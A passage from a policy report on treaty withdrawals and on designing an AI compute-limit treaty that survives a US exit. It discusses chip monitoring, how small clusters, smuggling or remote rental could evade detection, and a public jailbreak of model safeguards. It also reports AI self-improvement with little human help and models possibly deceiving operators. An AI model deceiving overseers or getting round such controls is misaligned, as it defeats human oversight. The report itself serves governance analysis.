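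| International Criminal Court | Hungary (notice June 2025); Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger (announced September 2025); four governments since July 2026 | Never joined; has urged members to leave since July 2026 | Local quarrels at first, then American pressure |

The withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munitions treaties owe little to the American example, since the United States was not a member of either. Delval and Rogers (2026), writing for an Estonian think tank, point out that Russia's western neighbours joined the landmine ban between 2003 and 2012 although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. These neighbours began to reconsider only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. While Joe Biden was president, Lithuania gave notice that it was leaving the cluster munitions convention. When it left the landmine ban as well, its foreign minister called Putin's Russia "the greatest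 long-term existential threat to Europe", according to The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*. All five countries that left the ban border Russia. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the Russian threat alone doesn't explain the withdrawals.

American policy may still have contributed. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that Poland and the Baltic states announced plans to leave the treaty soon after Washington suggested that it might attach conditions to defending NATO allies. A government that doubts its ally will want more weapons. If that is what happened, a weaker alliance damaged a disarmament treaty even though these countries were not following an American withdrawal.

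The countries leaving the Mine Ban Treaty influenced one another. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all gave notice on 27 June 2025, and Finland and Poland followed within eight weeks, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). On 18 July Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty while it fought Russia. The treaty doesn't allow suspension, and a party at war cannot complete a withdrawal, so Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) considers Ukraine still fully bound and in breach. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five departures the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland to make a million from 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Trump administration also reversed earlier American limits on using mines, but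 only late in 2025, after all five had given notice, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

Campaigners reported these developments alongside a rise in casualties, to at least 6,929 in 2025. The exits can't explain that rise, because the earliest took effect on 27 December, and the worst-hit countries, Myanmar and Syria, never joined. Three countries have meanwhile joined the ban. One of them, Lebanon, filed its papers on 1 May 2026 during a conflict on its territory, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The treaty now has 162 parties, compared with 166 before the exits took effect.

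Argentina is the clearest case of imitation. Two weeks after Trump announced that the United States would leave WHO, President Javier Milei, an admirer of his, announced that Argentina would too. He gave much the same reasons, above all the organisation's handling of the pandemic. In May 2025 his health minister and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. criticised WHO in a joint statement. The American example seems to have influenced Argentine voters only through their own president. Arias surveyed Argentines and told some of them about the American exit from the Paris Agreement, which had no meaningful effect on their support for the agreement or for international law. Those who read that Argentina itself might leave became less supportive.

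Israel also openly followed the United States. Days after the memorandum of 7 January 2026, its foreign minister said that he had reviewed the American list and would cut ties with several UN bodies on it. Israel had already broken with some of them, so the practical change was small.

Hungary announced its exit from the International Criminal Court in April 2025, on the day it received Benjamin Netanyahu, for whom the court had issued an arrest warrant. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which also announced exits, accused the court of neo-colonial justice. They had already left the West African bloc ECOWAS, which had suspended them after their coups. These exits arose from local disputes, but the four governments that have moved to leave since July 2026 did so after the United States urged members to go. Only Burundi and the Philippines left in the court's first 22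 years. The US campaign seems to have done more to draw members out in five months than US non-membership did in two decades. Some of the four may yet stay. In 2016 Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia announced their exits within weeks of one another, but only Burundi went through with it.

### Whether withdrawals come in waves

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most of the 387 withdrawals in their data were isolated, with one state leaving one organisation over a particular complaint. They add an exception that matters here, which is that others become more likely to leave after an economically or politically powerful state does. This rests on their earlier statistical work on about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. For each year, they compared the members that left with those that stayed, and found that earlier exits and disagreement with other members predicted departures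 better than nationalism did. Their brief gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

Their best example of a wave of withdrawals is from the UN Industrial Development Organization. Britain left in 2012, and Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia had all followed by 2017. The average organisation in their data has lost fewer than one member in its entire existence (387 withdrawals from 534 organisations). But when the United States left the UN body in 1996, only Australia followed soon afterwards. In 2012 many European governments were cutting their budgets and shared Britain's doubts about the organisation's value. The two political scientists accept that a shared grievance can look like contagion, as it did when several whaling countries left the International Whaling Commission over its ban on commercial whaling.

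Withdrawals also cluster when the world divides into blocs. The Axis powers and some of their sympathisers left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization between 1935 and 1940. The Soviet Union and its allies left WHO, UNESCO and other bodies between 1949 and 1952. These states were following a leader or an alliance, and most would not have left alone. The same could happen now, but it hasn't yet. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas extend their data to 2026 and still find no increase in exits. They also count only six formal organisations among the 66 entries on Trump's list, although the United States had never before left more than two in a year.

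Exits cluster more in treaties without organisations. In the data Schmidt used, 350 of the 572 unilateral exits came after another party had already left the same treaty, or about 1.6 followers for every first departure. Many of these later exits were presumably routine, so 350 is an upper limit on the number prompted by an earlier exit.

In *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi count more than 120 threats to withdraw and more than 50 exits across 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022, with some of the exits concentrated in a single organisation. Threats to leave regional organisations therefore seem to end in withdrawal more often than the 10% that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate for organisations in general, although some of the exits may not have followed a threat.

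The first leaver's experience also affects whether others follow. Stefanie Walter, a political scientist who studied European opinion after the British vote to leave the EU, argues in *Brexit Domino* that a withdrawal shows voters elsewhere what leaving would be like, so a successful exit encourages those who want to follow and a painful one deters them. Britain's negotiations were long and unpleasant, and no other country has left the EU. American exits deter others less because the United States is rich enough to absorb the costs. A smaller country that watched it leave WHO without paying its arrears might underestimate the consequences of its own exit.

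International organisations usually survive even a wave of withdrawals. A study of 532 organisations by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas finds that withdrawals in general don't lead to an organisation's death, but that the departure of founding members speeds it. Organisations that lost an economically powerful member tended to survive, often because they reformed or the member came back. The United States is both a founder and an economic power in most of the organisations it has left, so these findings suggest opposite outcomes for them.

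### The Paris Agreement and the treaties made without Washington

The Paris Agreement is the best counter-example because the United States has left it twice. No other government left after Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, and Nicaragua and Syria, the last two countries that had not signed, joined before the end of that year. IDDRI found in January 2026 that no other country had followed the second exit either, and no other party, including Milei's Argentina, seems to have given notice since. Apart from the United States, only Iran, Libya and Yemen are outside the agreement.

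However, a country can stay in an agreement and do less. Rajat Jariwal, another lawyer quoted by Farand, doesn't expect the climate regime to collapse but thinks the American exit will weaken the peer pressure that makes countries more ambitious. Only 13 parties submitted their new climate plans by the deadline of February 2025, three weeks after Trump's order. This is weak evidence for his view, because even fewer met the previous round's deadline in February 2020, and most of the missing plans arrived later in 2025 or afterwards.

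In February 2025 American delegates walked out of the UN talks on a tax convention and invited others to join them, but none did. The Pandemic Agreement and the treaty on the high seas also went ahead without American ratification. The oldest of these examples is the landmine ban, which Canada and a group of mostly middle powers completed in 1997 without the United States. The United States nevertheless almost stopped using antipersonnel mines and became the largest donor to clearing them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that American absence made the Pandemic Agreement easier to reach. That may be true of the main text, but WHO members have since failed to agree on the annex that would make it work.

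Other countries find it harder to proceed without the United States when Washington tries to stop them. In April 2025 it left talks at the International Maritime Organization on charging ships for their emissions, and a large majority approved the plan without it. Before the final vote in October, the administration threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa bans. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Some oil exporters opposed the plan for their own reasons, but it had won a large majority six months earlier.

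Precedent has therefore had little influence so far, except between political allies, while American pressure has had a strong influence. On AI, other governments probably won't abandon the Call for Control just because the United States didn't sign it, but they could abandon a binding successor if Washington used tariffs to pressure them.

### Money

Withholding money from the UN also affects people who had no part in the dispute. The UN cannot borrow to cover unpaid dues, and a budget rule worsens the shortage by requiring it to credit members for unspent money, even when the money went unspent because members never paid it. In January 2026 António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" and said that cash for regular operations could run out by July. The American payment in September eased the shortage. The approved regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, 7% less than the year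 before by IDDRI's count. UN officials cite a 15% cut, which seems to be measured from a different baseline. The budget removed about 2,900 posts.

The largest measured effect was on peacekeeping. In October 2025 the UN began to withdraw about a quarter of the soldiers and police in nine missions, because it expected the United States to pay only part of its share. Some of those missions protect the teams that clear mines and collect weapons after a ceasefire.

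The UN's cash shortage has affected inspectors less than the UN's disarmament office, because the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate bill their own members and the United States still belongs to both. The disarmament office draws on the UN's regular budget, so hiring freezes and lost posts affect the people who organise treaty meetings, though its losses are hard to separate from the UN's wider cutbacks. Nothing suggests that the shortage has yet prevented a nuclear or chemical inspection.

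Trump's freeze on foreign aid in January 2025 had nothing to do with the landmine ban, so landmine clearance is a good test of whether funding cuts can affect work under an unrelated agreement. According to The National, the freeze disrupted clearance programmes around the world. Total funding nevertheless remained stable in 2025, and five donors provided 62% of it. Ukraine received 28%, while Iraq, Afghanistan and Colombia got less than before. Teams also declared less land safe than in 2024. The freeze did affect clearance, but other donors covered much of the loss and gave priority to the war in Ukraine.

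Unpaid dues have already delayed AI talks, though the United States wasn't responsible. In 2017 the UN cancelled the first formal meeting of government experts on autonomous weapons because several countries, chiefly Brazil, had not paid. The experts met three months later. The UN's AI panel is also vulnerable to funding shortages, because the General Assembly told the secretariat to support it from existing resources, which are shrinking. One willing government could cover the cost of a few staff.

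If an inspectorate used the UN's scale of dues and the United States stayed out, the other members would each have to pay about 28% more to raise the same sum. WHO's members accepted a smaller increase after the American exit, but WHO still made deep cuts. The loss of American money therefore has a moderate effect on other agreements. It harms field operations more than treaties, and would matter for AI mainly if governments built something expensive, such as an inspectorate.

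### People

Agreements depend on people who know how to negotiate and check them, and these people take a long time to replace. In July 2025 the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in one day and merged its bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation. It isn't clear how many of them had worked on treaties. Five months earlier, the agency that looks after American nuclear warheads had dismissed around 300 people, then tried to rehire nearly all of them within days when officials realised what their jobs were. The State Department's reorganisation also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose work includes AI, so the government moved some capacity as well as cutting some.

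Inspection expertise is probably lost more through lack of practice than through dismissals. When the 1991 START treaty expired in December 2009, American and Russian inspectors went about 16 months without visiting each other's bases before New START inspections began. People who had run the old inspections helped to write the new rules, and negotiators completed the treaty in about a year. The present gap began in March 2020 and is approaching seven years. Officers who led inspection teams at that time may well have retired, and younger colleagues have never inspected a Russian missile or escorted a Russian team around an American base. No statistical study has measured this effect, but the comparison suggests that a successor to New START would take longer to write, even if both presidents wanted one.

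Withdrawal from an organisation can also cut people off from its work. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note on Good Authority that some bodies debate whether citizens of a departing state may keep their jobs. Americans who attended as delegates also lose their contacts there. Linzer and Bhatia write that the Freedom Online Coalition, which Washington is leaving, also let civil society experts press government negotiators directly over the cybercrime treaty.

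Nuclear inspectors have skills that would be useful for checking AI developers. New START teams counted covered warheads, so that each side could confirm the number without learning the design. AI inspectors will face a similar problem, because a company has to prove something about a model without revealing how it works. Experienced inspectors also know how to agree on a procedure for a disputed reading and how to write a report that both governments will accept. They don't know how to test a model, but the companies do, as do institutes such as Britain's, which are hiring. AI rules therefore depend less on the shrinking agencies than nuclear arms control does. The agencies' decline affects AI mainly through the loss of the few people who have negotiated checks with a hostile government.

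### Bargaining

The longest record of one agreement's weakening affecting others comes from governments that withhold consent to one agreement because of losses under another. Russia dropped START II the day after the American exit from the ABM Treaty took effect. Similarly, under its 2008 national defence strategy, Brazil will accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers have made significant progress on their own disarmament. Brazil has since refused the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which more than 140 states have brought into force. It has remained in the NPT, so the damage to the regime has been weaker verification in one large country.

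Egypt links agreements on different kinds of weapons. It has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and has not ratified the BWC, which it signed in 1972, because Israel has nuclear weapons and remains outside the NPT. A failure in the nuclear regime has therefore left a gap in the chemical and biological ones for decades. The link may also suit Egypt's government by sparing it inspections that it might not want anyway. Brazil's navy has a similar motive for avoiding inspections, because it wants to protect the design of its centrifuges. It is difficult to tell whether a government is refusing on principle or using the principle as an excuse, and it may be doing both.

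The statistical evidence is weaker than these cases. Schmidt's finding that economic and security exits reduce cooperation in other fields rests partly on treaties he counted in both groups, such as an economic agreement that also covers the environment. When he left these out, the number of economic and security exits fell from 129 to 77, and the effect on other fields became less pronounced. His study of France also suggests a limit to the damage, since other countries sometimes find it easier to agree while the one that left is at odds with them. While France was at odds with its NATO allies after 1966, the United States used France's isolation in Europe to complete a major round of tariff cuts. The United States, the Soviet Union and others also concluded the NPT, which France joined only in 1992.

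Even so, bargaining seems the most likely of the four channels to affect AI rules, because countries already have demands they could raise in AI talks. China objects to American chip controls and could refuse to discuss testing until Washington relaxes them. Many developing countries remember waiting for vaccines after sharing their data, and could ask for computing power before accepting outside checks on AI. A non-nuclear state that has watched New START lapse has reason to doubt any bargain in which it accepts inspectors now and the strongest powers promise restraint later, and Brazil's formula would apply almost word for word to an AI inspectorate.

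Links between agreements can also help them. In 1995 the parties to the NPT made it permanent, partly because the nuclear powers promised to finish a test ban treaty by the end of 1996. They met that deadline, although the US Senate later rejected the test ban treaty.

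## How an AI agreement could be built to survive a withdrawal

Governments that write a binding AI treaty will have to assume that the United States may join it and later leave. Nobody has opened negotiations on such a treaty, but researchers have published a full draft of one and a separate study of when its limits should end. The two papers differ on how a country should be allowed to leave.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

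*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task, a narrower meaning than the Trump administration gives to "super intelligence". The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that such a system would probably cause human extinction. The halt would last until researchers know how to build one safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press every other country to join.

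The draft limits computing power because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Countries would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The ban starts well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the EU's strictest duties for AI models begin at 10²⁵.

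Inspectors can enforce a limit on operations because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. The draft counts these in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Anyone with more than 16 units (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared facility. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, though the full search for them would take about two years.

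| Chips in the cluster (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for finding it | How foreign governments could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power lines, press reports |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites and power use |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections; satellites are unreliable |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |
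| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | The same, with less confidence |

Once inspectors had found the chips, they could check what the chips were doing by measuring power use and network traffic, or by rerunning a sample of the work the owner had declared. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but could not easily train a large model.

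The agreement would be governed by a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could order surprise inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 visits a year in each country. But it must approve each visit by consensus, so either founder could apparently block an inspection of itself. This is a serious flaw in a treaty for two countries that distrust each other, although both could still monitor each other with their own satellites and spies.

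A party could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the NPT. During the notice period, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the other parties could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

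These terms might deter a small country from leaving. But an American president who had decided to leave would probably not ship most of the country's AI chips abroad, and no government is likely to bomb data centres in Virginia. Unless the council had already admitted others, China would be its only remaining member and would have to pay its whole budget, because members fund it. The draft is therefore weakest if one of its two founders leaves.

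Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the text. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Either option would strongly discourage withdrawal, but it would also let a rival switch off hospitals' and banks' AI services during a crisis. The armed forces of both countries would surely object.

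### When the limits should end

Finke starts from a similar limit on computing power and asks when the parties should raise or abolish it. The study surveys eight agreements, including START, the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None defines conditions under which its purpose would count as achieved and the agreement would end. They mostly deal with what happens when a state wants to leave before that point.

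The study judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed from most to least important. Accuracy means that the condition reflects the real danger, even if companies try to meet it only on paper. Preserving sovereignty means that governments have a plausible way out if they change their minds about the risk. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the condition has been met. Precedent means that something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

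| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit is permanent unless all agree | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A party leaves over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Governments have set up a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
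| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to define. One developer paid testers to break a model's safeguards, and in about 3,000 hours they found no method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had raised the limit after the first test would soon have regretted it.

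Finke therefore recommends applying the limits immediately for five years and using that time to work out the conditions. A new organisation would propose the conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't then agree on them, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

The precedent is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985, whose parties promised research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The five-year term should make a government with doubts less tempted to withdraw, since it can wait for the term to end. But the treaty could also lapse at that point, as New START did. The study mentions a variation in which a chosen group of parties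 approves the conditions. This would make it harder for one government to end the limits by refusing to approve any conditions.

### Why the notice period is four months

The four-month notice period comes from an estimate of how quickly an outsider could catch up. Finke imagines that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Finke assumes this limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to training a frontier model. The fastest current plans for a one-gigawatt data centre allow 12 months for construction, but the quickest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four.

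A party that gave notice when construction started would therefore be free to resume training at about the time the outsider's data centre opened. With a longer notice period, it could still be bound while the outsider overtook it. The estimate depends on construction not getting faster and on the parties having no reliable way to detect an outsider's chips before they arrive.

So the four months protect the state that leaves. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months to give the remaining states time to make sure the departing state can't build anything dangerous. Neither period was designed for a withdrawal by the country already ahead.

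If no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty limited battleships, and no party could end it before the last day of 1936. Japan waited until then to leave, and gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. A ban on leaving can evidently hold for 14 years. But the treaty made no provision for the others to continue if one country left, so Japan's notice ended the limits for everyone.

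### A withdrawal month by month

Suppose the United States, China and 40 other countries have kept to a computing limit for three years. A country must give four months' notice to withdraw, and nobody monitors chips. On 1 March the United States gives notice, saying it suspects a rival of cheating, so the limit will stop applying to it on 1 July.

| Month | What the others can see | What they can build | What they must decide |
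|---|---|---|---|
| March | The notice, and large American data centres on satellite images, but not what the chips are doing | A data centre that could open by July at record speed; most would take a year | Whether to give notice themselves |
| April | New power connections, chip orders and hiring, all of them legal | Training plans and software for data centres they already have | Whether to offer the United States a higher limit, or an inspection of its rival, if it revokes the notice |
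| May | Little more; an illegal American run would look like ordinary use | Facilities begun in March; anything begun now will miss July | Whether to keep the limit without the United States, and whether to restrict trade with it |
| June | Perhaps slower or dearer American AI services, as companies set chips aside for training | The fastest projects install their chips | Whether to leave, stay, or stay with a higher limit |

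On 1 July the United States would not need to build anything, because a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could pass 10²⁴ operations in about three hours and reach 10²⁶ in 12 days. Finke puts the usual American lead over China at about seven months, so four months of preparation would not be enough for China to close it.

China's most important decision is in March. If it waits until May to give notice, it will be bound until September while American companies train models freely. Its safest course is to give notice on the first day and revoke it later if the United States changes its mind. Other countries with AI companies would reason the same way, and the treaty could be close to collapse within a week, before anyone knew whether the United States was serious about leaving.

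Drafters could reduce this pressure by letting any party that gives notice within, say, 60 days of the first notice leave on the same date, so that nobody would lose by waiting to see what happened. They could also let the remaining parties raise the limit together without leaving. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 allowed its members to build bigger ships if an outsider did. When Japan refused to say how large its new battleships were, the United States, Britain and France raised the tonnage limit in 1938 and kept the rest of the treaty until war broke out the next year.

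Chip monitoring changes the example more than either clause. Under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. In March the other parties would know roughly how much the United States could train after July. In April they would learn about new chips before they arrived. Inspectors inside the data centres could confirm in May that nobody had started a banned run early, and in June they would notice if technicians installed the fast cables that training needs. China could then wait until May or June to decide, because it could tell a bargaining tactic from real preparations to race. In the repeated game, too, quick detection made up for doubts about whether a partner would stay.

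Monitoring also weakens the argument for a four-month notice period. If parties could see an outsider acquiring chips long before it used them, they could accept a longer period without fear of being overtaken. But inspections in the United States would presumably end on 1 July, and the other parties' information would become less useful with each new shipment of chips.

### Starting the treaty and keeping outsiders from gaining

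A treaty's rules on entry into force determine which countries can keep it from taking effect. The test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries, so any of them can block it, and it is still not in force after 30 years. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the gases it covered. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by parties that together own a certain share of the world's AI chips. A high share would in practice require US ratification without giving smaller countries a veto.

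A treaty that requires the United States to join before it takes effect could still continue if the United States later left. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. China might well insist on a clause ending the treaty if the United States left, because it would not want to be bound while American companies were free.

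The Montreal Protocol also shows how trade restrictions can discourage countries from staying outside an agreement. A year after it took effect, members stopped importing CFCs and similar gases from non-members. They later stopped exporting the gases to non-members and limited imports from them of products containing the gases, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were keeping to the protocol's limits were exempt, so the restrictions depended more on conduct than on membership. South Korea, a large exporter of household appliances, joined in 1992 and is the usual example of a country persuaded by these restrictions. Every UN member now belongs, and Finke notes that no country has withdrawn.

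Scher and colleagues apply the same idea to chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to outsiders. This threat gives most countries a strong reason to join. It would work less well against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. If Taiwan and the Netherlands refused to sell to a United States that had left, American companies would run short over a few years as their chips aged. Both countries rely on American protection, though, and would be very reluctant to refuse.

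Existing American controls suggest that limits on chip sales can be evaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand, an accusation China disputes. A treaty with many members could draw on more customs services and sales records than the United States has alone, but it would also have to stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries.

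Governments could also begin with whichever countries are willing. The landmine ban began this way, but the most important countries for AI are the least likely to volunteer. Scher and colleagues think the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that the United States and China could pause together for perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. An agreement among only the countries that signed the Call for Control would restrain almost no frontier developers. Those countries could still test inspection methods on their own data centres, so that the methods were ready if a larger country joined.

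The draft's path starts with the United States and China, which would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. Limits would come only after that. This order suits an agreement with a partner that may leave, because if the United States quit during the second stage, China would lose some information but would not have dismantled anything.

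### An inspectorate like the IAEA

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and António Guterres welcomed the idea in June. A UN advisory body decided in 2024 not to recommend such an agency yet. Finland and Norway revived the idea with the Call for Control.

The IAEA is related to the UN but has its own members, budget and governing board. It is legally separate from the NPT, which helps when a country leaves a treaty. IAEA inspectors visit some reactors in India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, because the suppliers made inspections a condition of sale. An AI agency could attach inspections to chips in the same way, so that a buyer who left the AI treaty would still owe access to the chips it had already bought. Someone would have to enforce the contract, and the United States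 buys most of its chips from its own companies.

Monitoring an AI agreement would be less difficult than it sounds, because most AI chips sit in relatively few large data centres. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 facilities and runs over 1,400 cameras and about 400 radiation and other sensors, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues.

The main difficulty with the IAEA comparison is that the agency's full checks apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency would have to concentrate on the leading powers. New START is a closer model for them, since two rivals inspected each other and neither had to trust an agency's staff. The draft combines the two approaches by having a technical body collect the data and pass all of it to American and Chinese verification teams. Middle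 powers might prefer a UN agency, where they would have a vote, but Washington opposes global governance of AI, and American and Chinese officials would probably trust their own inspectors more.

### Software, proof and politics

Limits on computing power weaken as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after the five years that Finke recommends, a training run at the limit would achieve what had taken 243 times as many operations at the start. Sixteen chips, the largest cluster that could escape registration, could do the work of about 3,900 at the start. Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself.

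The draft would therefore restrict research as well. Countries would ban work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips but allow AI research for specific uses such as medicine. Perhaps 5,000 people work on frontier models at the top companies, so governments could interview many of them, place auditors in risky organisations and protect whistleblowers. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because a few people with ordinary computers can make progress on an algorithm, and a government that could decide which ideas scientists may explore would have great power over them. The alternative is to lower the computing limit every year, which would eventually restrict home computers.

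The draft is also out of date in one respect. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not yet do much to advance AI research, so they focused on training and worried less about how people used finished models. By late 2026, according to The Straits Times, AI systems had begun to improve themselves with little human help. If that continues, inspectors would have to check what models are doing as well as how companies train them, which Scher and colleagues concede would be much harder.

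In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US government laboratory, doubt that anyone can yet verify what an AI system will do. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from its warheads, and experts on both sides accepted the result. No comparable measurement exists for whether an AI model might escalate a war or deceive its operators. Fujimoto and Benz see the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because dual-use technology and widely spread skills and companies also prevented agreement on inspections there.

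Counting chips avoids much of this problem, since inspectors can see that a data centre is too big without predicting a model's behaviour. But satellites may miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. That cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, so a single small site matters less than a government that runs many of them. Secure monitoring devices built into the chips would take an estimated two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

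Politics is the largest obstacle. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Kyle Chan and other experts on US–China relations think any AI arms control treaty is very unlikely soon. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that even the older nuclear treaties are unlikely to be rebuilt while three rival nuclear powers have unresolved disputes. It considers narrow agreements on AI in nuclear forces more promising. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the arrangements that Trump and Xi made in September as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

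Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a Chinese state media commentary, raises the further objection that Washington could use the language of arms control to lock existing technological gaps into international rules. The draft partly answers this by giving China an equal veto, but it also bans research on better AI chips, where China is behind. American critics could reply that the United States would give up its lead in models. Both complaints are fair, and an agreement that froze the two countries' advantages would need to offer each something in return.

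Supporters' best reply is that political views can change suddenly, and governments then use whatever texts are ready. American, British and Soviet officials had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1958 without success, but after the Cuban missile crisis they settled a partial ban in under two weeks in July 1963. They left out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections, and banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. A first AI treaty could likewise limit only data centres with more than 10,000 chips, which satellites can generally find. It would miss smaller sites, but the remaining parties could keep watching the largest data centres of a country that had left.
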